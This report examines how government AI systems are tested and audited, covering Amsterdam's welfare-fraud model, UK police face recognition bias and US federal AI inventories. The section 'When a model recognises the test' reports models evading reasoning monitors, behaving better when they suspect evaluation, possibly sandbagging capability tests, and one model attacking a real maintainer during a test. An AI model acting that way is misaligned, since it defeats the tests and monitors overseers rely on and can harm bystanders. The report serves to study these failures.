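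The published threshold is based on computing power, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. The NSA's benchmark is meant to measure the dangerous ability directly, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

### What a capability score leaves out

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. They may remove the filters, add tools and allow many attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same. The score shows the least the model can do, since another team might get more out of it. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks and the threshold for being covered is 20. With better tools, the same model might solve 24 and would then be covered. These numbers are invented because the real ones are secret.

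A low score from a thorough team is still valuable, perhaps more than a good result for a filter. If a model really can't plan a break-in, it doesn't matter much whether someone gets past its safeguards. The agency can also change the system prompt without repeating that part of the testing.

A high score doesn't make a model unsafe for every purpose. A model that can attack a power grid might answer housing questions perfectly well on a web page where it has no tools and no access to other systems. A much weaker model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still invent filing deadlines. Four kinds of test answer four different questions about the same model:

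| Test | Question | Use to the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Can the model do something dangerous if testers help it? | Shows what an attacker might gain by taking control of it |
| Safeguard test | Does the product refuse or block such requests? | Shows how hard it is to misuse |
| Uplift study | How much better do people do with the model than without it? | Shows how much the model adds to what an attacker already has |
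| Test in the intended use | Do claimants get correct answers? | Shows whether the chatbot does its job |

The published finding on Kimi K3 belongs in the second row. Khanna quotes the British and American testers as writing that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" offensive cyber operations. This shows that the model would attempt such operations, but not how capable it was of carrying them out.

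Uplift studies need a comparison group, which GAO's covert test of four chatbots did not have. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the renamed centre's draft guide to such studies on 24 November, and the public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies need human participants and take time, so they would be difficult to fit into a 30-day window.

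### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. That assumption has weakened because models increasingly notice signs that they are being tested, such as an implausible company name or an overly convenient chance to misbehave. A model that notices might behave better than it normally would, or perform below its ability on a dangerous task.

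GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's tests and risks (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). An equal score from a model that recognises more tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the earlier score was. The monitors that might catch misconduct the tests miss have also become a little less reliable.

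In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took hostile actions against a real software project and its maintainer during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. It reports that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario with variations.

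In one variation, the researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real, but doesn't rule it out, because the model may not have believed what it was told.

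Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have improved their behaviour, or they may simply have been more careful because they suspected a test. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, v its attack rate in those runs, and u its attack rate in the others. Then:

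measured rate = a × v + (1 − a) × u

Take an older model that attacks in 20% of runs and recognises 10% of them, and a newer one that attacks in 10% and recognises 60%. (These are not the institute's figures.) If neither ever attacks when it recognises a test, v is zero, and u is the measured rate divided by 1 − a:

| | Measured rate | Runs recognised | Rate when not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
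| Older model | 20% | 10% | 22% |
| Newer model | 10% | 60% | 25% |

The measured rate has halved, but the newer model is slightly more likely to attack when it takes the situation to be real. Under a different assumption about v, the newer model could be a genuine improvement. Testers can narrow the possibilities by reporting separate attack rates for runs in which the model mentioned a test and runs in which it did not. This comparison is rough because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the runs in which it mentions one may be the least realistic.

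Capability tests face a version of this problem that is harder to detect. A model that deliberately failed some hacking tasks would look like one that couldn't do them, so a low score would give officials little evidence that the model lacked the skill. Testers can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks but solving harder ones, or retrain a copy on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Because the American benchmark is classified, outside researchers can't tell whether the government's testers use either method.

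## Evidence from pilots and systems in use

Test results may not carry over to real use if a model recognises the test and behaves differently afterwards. They can also fail to carry over for more ordinary reasons. Amsterdam's software for screening welfare applications and the British police's face recognition software cannot recognise a test, but their error rates for different groups of people still changed with the applicants, the settings and the staff working with them.

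### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model to pick out the welfare applications that staff should investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Welfare department officials believed the model could help them prevent fraud while protecting citizens' rights, according to a feature carried by the Pulitzer Center.

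The model, Smart Check, calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant. These did not include gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that other facts could act as proxies for them. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model's history, drawing on the city's code and on tests the city ran for the journalists.

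The city trained the model on past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", although they normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model may have learned the staff's suspicions as well as their knowledge.

#### The first version and its correction

Before the model could affect anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city checked for bias by comparing each group's false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. Officials chose this measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

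The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than foreign nationals.

Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the first version:

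| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others counted as worth investigating. Because these base rates differed so much, an imperfect model couldn't equalise every measure. Nobody could tell how much of the difference in base rates was real and how much came from the way staff had judged earlier cases.

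The city corrected the model by changing how much each training case counted. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction widened this gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

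Before the pilot ended, the City of Amsterdam wrote in the Dutch register of government algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also wrote that the model could do better than a staff member at identifying which applications needed investigation.

#### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application, and its flags led to real investigations. The model's bias had reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreign nationals. The number of investigations rose, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

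Investigations probably rose because the model's threshold was too low for the real applicants. Lighthouse Reports reaches this conclusion and says Amsterdam could easily have raised the threshold. A model with the same error rates makes more wrong flags when fewer applications are worth investigating. Suppose it catches 80% of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications are worth investigating, it makes 400 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. If only 70 are, it makes 56 correct flags and about 233 wrong ones.

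The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If a hypothetical pilot covered 1,000 men and 1,000 women and wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. Three months of applications from one city may not be enough to measure such differences precisely.

The pilot also lacked a comparison group, because the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the city had sent a random half of the applications through the old process, it could have compared the model with the caseworkers under the same conditions. The exact figures are also slightly uncertain, because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data and privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records. The journalists found no sign, however, that the city had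 altered the numbers.

Amsterdam's experience is evidence that a correction checked on old cases may not work on new ones. It doesn't prove that a fair fraud model is impossible, since the city tried only one model and one correction. The city learned that its correction had failed because it measured again and was prepared to stop. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

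### Face recognition in the Police National Database

In retrospective face recognition, British police compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. Live systems instead scan people walking past a camera. Police run around 25,000 retrospective searches a month in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

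The software lists the most similar faces, and a match threshold sets how similar a face must be to appear. A higher threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the database's software, made by Cognitec, at several thresholds (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It used pictures of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups.

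They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the reference set and 3,914 for people who were not. In the second kind of search, any face above the threshold is a false match:

| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
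| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The size of the bias depends on the threshold and on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a gap in percentage points. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match almost 100 times as often as searches for white women, for whom the rate was 0.1%, and the gap was 10 percentage points. At 0.70, the ratio was only about five to one, but the gap was 57 points. A police force that reported only the ratio could therefore appear fairer after lowering its threshold.

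At 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it now found the groups at different rates: 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

#### From volunteers to real searches

A false match mainly puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, because they may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture, so the harm also depends on whose pictures officers use for searches. The laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 37% of the false matches at the top of the list when each group had the same number of search pictures, and 9% when the pictures were in proportion to police arrests, even though only about 1% of the people arrested were Black women.

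The laboratory's pictures were also better than many that officers use. The volunteers' faces were in focus and large in the frame, while a security camera might catch a blurred face from above. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test set, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory's rates are therefore a poor forecast of error rates in real searches, but they are good evidence that the software treats groups differently and that the size of the difference depends on the threshold.

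### A threshold raised and lowered again

The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the Council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

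The forces had good reason to worry that a threshold that removes false matches may also hide a dangerous offender. But the fall in matches doesn't show how many useful leads they lost. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the correct matches. Most of the lost matches were wrong if real searches behaved the same way, but many may have been right if blurred pictures give correct matches much lower scores. The police could have settled this by following up a random sample of the lost matches to see which ones later evidence confirmed.

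The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use, but the Home Office's own summary suggests that it is 0.80 or below. The summary gives a success rate of over 99% at the police's operational setting when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups were large.

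The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in the week before the public did. The ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given that the office regularly spoke with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

#### Officers as the safeguard

The Home Office's defence is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at the possible matches, an investigating officer reviews any that the operator confirms, and both must look for other evidence. The laboratory did not test these checks. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, which reported in November 2026, to examine them.

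Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of an inspection of UK police use of the technology. It reports that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence, and that some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on matches that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

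*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, mentions a man police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after retrospective face recognition software confused him with someone else. This case weakens the Home Office's defence but doesn't show how often the checks fail. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

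#### The official position in November 2026

The government now plans a specific law on police face recognition. Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and an independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces can start using a replacement for the Cognitec software in 2027, a year later than the Home Office had expected.

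The Home Office describes the replacement as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". In a more careful 2025 summary, it said the new software can run at settings where groups do not differ significantly. The old software also had such a setting, 0.85, at which the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false matches. Whether the new software is fairer in use will therefore depend on the threshold that forces choose and whether they keep it when leads become scarce. The laboratory's *Idemia NPL Equitability Report* (2025) also relied on the same set of volunteers, so the result needs confirming with the pictures officers submit.

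### Live cameras in Essex

Two tests of Essex Police's live facial recognition system led to different conclusions. In a field trial by University of Cambridge researchers, 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At the force's usual threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. A wanted Black person walking past the vans would therefore have been at greater risk of arrest than a wanted white person.

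The National Physical Laboratory tested the same company's software on its stored data from volunteers. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. The pattern was still similar, with the software matching Black men most often and white men least often. Chance could explain these differences, but the lack of statistical significance does not show that the groups are equal.

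Accounts of the two studies also differ on false matches. Essex Police write in *LFR understanding the results* (2026) that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified in Chelmsford were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants, and that the researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. If each misidentified person had a 25% chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. These six cases justify another test but are too few to estimate the size of any disparity.

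The force paused its use of the cameras, worked with the supplier and asked for another academic assessment. It has since revised its procedures and says it is ready to resume.

### Why results change in use

A system's error rates can differ between testing and use, even when the model stays the same, because the population or the threshold is different. Amsterdam and the British police encountered these two common causes. A test on a balanced sample is useful for comparing groups because it includes enough people from each. To predict how many people a system will harm, an agency must reweight the results to match the people the system will be used on, as the laboratory did with arrest figures.

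The same software can do more or less harm depending on how well staff check its results. Suppose a search produces a false match 5% of the time. If officers reject nine out of ten false matches, 0.5% of searches lead them to the wrong person, compared with 2.5% if they reject only half. Arun Vemury, an adviser at the US Department of Homeland Security, argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Leaders Are Shifting From 'Mitigating' to 'Managing' AI Bias* (2026) that people and machines often fail in different ways, so a good combination can outperform either alone. This argument is harder to apply to face recognition, because the software searches millions of photographs for the most similar faces, which people are also most likely to confuse.

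Staff can also trust a system too little. Caseworkers who have seen many false alarms may dismiss correct alerts and so catch very little fraud in practice, even if the model found most of it in a test. An agency can check for both problems by recording what staff thought before they saw the output and what they decided afterwards.

After an update, a system may perform better or worse than its earlier test results showed. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was already available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its later upgrades significantly reduced bias, but only a test of the new version in the police's own setting could confirm that. Old results can also stay on file for years. The Essex Police equality assessment (2026) lists American test results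 from July 2022, which the supplier provided during procurement.

An update to a language model system may be a one-sentence change to the system prompt. If the housing agency adds an instruction to give shorter answers, its chatbot may start leaving out exceptions to the rules, which would harm people with unusual households first.

### When to test again

US federal agencies must plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. OMB also counts changes in "the conditions or context" in which a system is used, such as a new purpose or a much wider scope, even if the software stays the same. The British decision to lower the threshold again would very probably have required a reassessment under this definition.

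The definition has a practical weakness. An official has to judge whether a change alters the system's impact before seeing the test results that would show it. The official may also be the person who wants the change. An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance which changes require which tests. For the housing chatbot, the list might look like this:

| Change | Why the old results may not hold | Tests to repeat |
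|---|---|---|
| Vendor replaces the model or edits its instructions | Any answer may change | Fixed questions, attacks and bias audit |
| Agency changes a filter or threshold | Error rates may move by different amounts for each group | Error rates by group at the new setting |
| Agency adds Polish | Nobody has tested answers in Polish | Accuracy and bias audit in Polish |
| Caseworkers start using the chatbot's verdict in appeals | A mistake can now affect two decisions | Trial with caseworkers and chatbot together |
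| Government changes the allowance rules | Answers that were correct are now wrong | Questions on the new rules |

Requiring a full retest after every small edit would be expensive and might discourage the vendor from fixing faults. A reasonable compromise is to run a fixed set of questions after each change and order the larger tests if the results change or the edit is on the list. The agency can also run the same questions every night, which may reveal an update the vendor forgot to announce.

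### What monitoring adds

OMB requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the AI after deployment, and changes in its context or data. A test done before deployment can't do this, because its designers have to guess how people will use the system. Monitoring can find questions that the testers didn't think to ask, a sudden rise in successful appeals, or an office where staff accept every recommendation.

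Checking random conversations is less good at finding gradual changes. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer 2% of the time and staff check 200 random conversations a month, finding about four wrong answers on average. If they investigate when they find ten or more, they will have a false alarm in less than 1% of months. But if the error rate doubles to 4%, they will find ten or more in only about 28% of months, so the problem will probably last several months before anyone investigates. Checking more conversations shortens the delay.

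Random selection is important here because complaints, though easy to collect, come from people who know that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to object. Someone whom the chatbot wrongly turns away may believe its answer and not complain.

### Limits of field evidence

Field data often record only one kind of error. London's Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts from 3.1 million faces scanned by live cameras, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority, and officers dismissed four of the alerts before approaching anyone. That rate is very low, but the police can't count the wanted people the cameras missed. In Essex, the researchers could measure misses only because they knew which actors were on the watchlist.

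A trial with few results is hard to interpret. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from live facial recognition. Perhaps no wanted people walked past, or the cameras missed them.

Even a complete count of false alerts can produce very different error rates, depending on what it is divided by. Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces, made 122 arrests and received nine incorrect alerts, and a civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated the error rate. Nine errors are about one in 150,000 faces, which is the rate that matters to a passer-by. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is about 7% if each arrest came from one correct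 alert and there were no other alerts.

Arrests and crime figures are even weaker evidence. The Home Office credits a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests, and cites a 10.5% fall in crime there from the previous year. The arrests show that the cameras can find wanted people. The fall in crime could have had other causes, and attributing it to the cameras would require comparing Croydon with similar areas that did not have them.

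If fraud investigators look only at flagged applications, they will never discover a type of fraud that the model misses, and a new model trained on their findings will probably miss it too. Investigating a few applications at random would break this cycle but would also subject some honest people to bank checks and home visits. A short review of documents the agency already holds would be less intrusive but would miss some fraud.

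Gathering field evidence can also burden the people being assessed. In Amsterdam's pilot, wrongly flagged applicants went through real investigations before the city learned that its correction had failed. The earlier trial on old applications had avoided this, but it had not revealed the reversed bias. The city could have let the model score new applications for three months while caseworkers screened them as usual, then checked the cases where the two disagreed. This would have shown how the model performed on current applicants before its scores led to any visits.

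## What reviews of the approval records have found

Amsterdam gave journalists its code and ran tests for them, so outsiders could work out how Smart Check had failed. Outsiders usually have only the summaries that agencies and employers must publish. Several studies have checked whether these summaries exist and what they contain. Such a review can show that a test is missing, but not whether a system is safe or fair, because the quality of the records may not reflect how careful the agency was or how harmful the system is.

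### The federal inventories

US agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and OMB combines these into one list that excludes the Defense Department. The 2025 list contains 3,611 uses. Accounts of it differ on basic figures. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and an increase of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to list research and development.

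Agencies classed about 430 of the uses, or 12%, as high-impact. They listed another 110 separately as uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not. The share of high-impact uses ranged from 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and 36% at the Justice Department to less than 1% at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which listed two among nearly 450. Agencies do different work, so unequal shares don't prove that anyone has misclassified a system. NASA, which listed one, says most of its AI is still in research. The low share at HHS is harder to explain, because OMB presumes that many medical uses are high-impact.

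Some AI uses are missing from agency inventories. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although reporting requirements had been developing since 2020. Officials told GAO that they couldn't determine why earlier inventories were missing, and cited poor documentation and staff turnover. The agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, and an internal list from 2024 included 21 uses, FedScoop reported. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) recommended that the IRS check the quality of its inventory entries and make clear to staff that every use belongs there, and the IRS agreed.

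Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that the descriptions in the entries that do appear are typically a single sentence long. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the VA had published more about its risk management in 2024 than in 2025. Friedler accepted that the VA might be taking the same care as before without publishing the details, but had less confidence in it as a result.

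### The April 2026 deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April deadline for OMB's minimum practices, and read the inventories that some had updated. The results included:

| Agency | What it reported or changed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices in place | Nothing, according to the department |
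| Veterans Affairs | Compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment | Nothing, according to the department |
| NASA | One high-impact use | An independent review and finished plans for monitoring |
| State | One use retired, two kept | Information on an appeal process for either use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A records system reclassified as not high-impact | Some of the practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
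| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact | No practices required after the change |
| General Services Administration | No use terminated | Any classification by risk |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | No public update | Public evidence of compliance |

The VA had the most work to do. It completed nine fields for each of its 90 deployed uses, which include tools that help to review colonoscopies and breast exams. The four uses it pulled back no longer had to meet the deadline, which was consistent with OMB's request that agencies take systems out of service until someone has tested them. The VA had listed well over 170 high-impact uses in total, so many were in development, in pilots or already retired. The April figures don't show how thoroughly it will test those that come into use later.

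A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency was still using a system that did not meet all the requirements, which OMB's rules forbid without a waiver. Both agencies recorded the gap. An entry of "in progress" is more informative than a blank field, and probably more informative than an unexplained "yes".

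These results don't establish a compliance rate for the whole government. The reporters relied on public inventories and statements from spokespeople, and nobody checked the test reports behind the entries. Agencies also had different requirements to meet, since one that classes no uses as high-impact has nothing to complete. HHS's two high-impact uses were both in pre-deployment, so it had no fields to fill in by April.

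#### Homeland Security in July

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages. In April these included Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph a person and confirm their identity by searching a database. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the two government shutdowns the department had been through didn't excuse missing a deadline everyone had known about for a year.

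The department filled in most of the safeguard fields in its July update. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the new entries with those from January. In January, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. In July, it listed the tool as deployed, with a start date of June 2025, so the tool had been in use for about a year before the public inventory showed it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns on digital rights, praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the safeguards.

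A blank field doesn't prove that nobody tested a system. DHS may have had complete files in April and published them late. If its files were incomplete, OMB's rules required it to stop using the systems. For three months, outsiders couldn't tell whether the files had been complete.

### When an agency changes the label

Agencies can be right to move a use out of the high-impact category, which exempts it from the required tests. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wrote its August 2026 hiring memo for agencies it considered "overly cautious", which had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Giving a tool that formats job announcements the same tests as one that rejects applicants would waste effort needed for riskier systems.

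The harder cases involve tools that inform a decision without making it. FedScoop quotes OPM as saying that AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use, because the official's review has to justify the decision by itself. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates could strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to any of the minimum practices. ICE had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier, when it labelled its own CV-screening tool high-impact.

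OPM's argument depends on officials having time for a real review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Agriculture Department, said the government no longer has the resources to keep a person involved. Rojas was talking about AI agents and network security, not hiring, and an official from Customs and Border Protection disagreed at the same event. Still, a determination that rests on human review should record how many cases each reviewer handles and how long they spend on each.

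An agency could also measure how much the AI's output affects staff decisions. It could give experienced staff 200 old applications, randomly attaching a favourable AI recommendation to half and an unfavourable one to the rest. If staff approve 60 of the first 100 and 55 of the second, the recommendation has little influence. If they approve 70 and 30, it would be difficult to argue that their review justifies the decisions independently of the AI. Friedler prefers to ask instead whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question is easier to answer, but it would bring in many more systems, including some that hardly affect decisions.

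#### Two children's services tools

In 2024, HHS classed a Palantir system as safety-impacting, the Biden-era label for uses that needed extra safeguards. The system extracts details about the parents of children separated from their families, so that staff can notice missing information and ask for it. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, HHS wrote in its 2025 inventory that the tool was presumed high-impact but only extracts data and isn't a principal basis for decisions. That description is plausible, but if the system wrongly marks a record as complete, staff may not look for the missing parent. Anex-Ries argues that there is very little room for error with these children.

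Another HHS entry from 2024 described a tool that would read reports about the safety of released children and recommend which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under a different name, but the entry no longer mentions priorities and classes the tool as not high-impact. The lower classification may be right if HHS removed the ranking function, but the risk is unchanged if it only rewrote the description. The inventory doesn't show which happened, though someone with access to the software could probably find out in an afternoon.

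DHS gives reasons for some of its changes but not others. It justified downgrading a visa database by describing it as an advanced search function. It gave no reason for downgrading a Customs and Border Protection identity tool for travellers, and it erased the safeguard information it had published in January. Bowman called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence. The old test results would still be useful to anyone checking the new label, even if that label is correct. DHS also upgraded one use, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, to high-impact.

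#### The same function under two labels

The strongest evidence of inconsistent classification comes from the VA Office of Inspector General, which is independent of the managers it reviews. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which staff may use with patient information. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, and the department did not apply the minimum practices to them. The department did classify Ambient AI Scribe, a tool for writing clinical notes, as high-impact.

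The inspectors found that 79 of the 135 chatbot prompts staff had shared in an internal application were clinical. In a sample of clinical prompts, the most common tasks were drafting notes and summarising patients' care, which is similar to the scribe's work. The same function therefore required testing before deployment in the scribe but not in the chatbots. Shared prompts aren't a random sample of use, so they don't show how often clinicians rely on the chatbots. The VA had no way to measure that. It also couldn't identify notes that AI had written, which made it hard to connect an error in a patient's record to a chatbot.

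The inspectors said that VA leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced their oversight decisions (quoted in FedScoop). OMB's memo directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, so the leaders followed one part of it but neglected another. The VA accepted the recommendation to evaluate the chatbots as high-impact and require safeguards.

This finding is also relevant to the Energy Department's decision in April to reclassify two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. If staff there write emails with them, the new label is reasonable. An agency can't tell from a product's name how staff use it, and the VA's experience suggests checking a sample of prompts before deciding.

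#### Waivers and pilots

Waivers have been rare. FedScoop describes only one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department waived the tool's independent review and reported the waiver to OMB, but it also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver. The department may have been cautious, or someone may have misunderstood the form.

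Few waivers could mean that agencies are complying, or that they are reclassifying uses to avoid the tests. An agency that wanted to avoid a test would have good reason to prefer reclassification to a waiver, because nobody has to certify it again every year. The 110 uses in the "presumed but determined not" category far outnumber the known waivers, but that doesn't show how many of the 110 findings are wrong. A reviewer could estimate that by drawing 20 of them at random, reading the full reasoning and watching staff use the tools.

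Agencies can also postpone work on safeguards by classifying a tool as a pilot. In July, ICE listed its licence-plate tool as a pilot again, although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. ICE gave no reason and removed the safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". Returning to a small, short trial would be a sensible response to unfinished tests. But if officers were still using the tool as widely as before, it would not meet OMB's conditions for a pilot.

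### New York City's missing audits

New York's Local Law 144 makes employers publish their bias audits, so researchers can look for them without asking permission. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search by 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They looked for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list based mainly on firms that had hired Cornell graduates. Each student searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not apply. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed.

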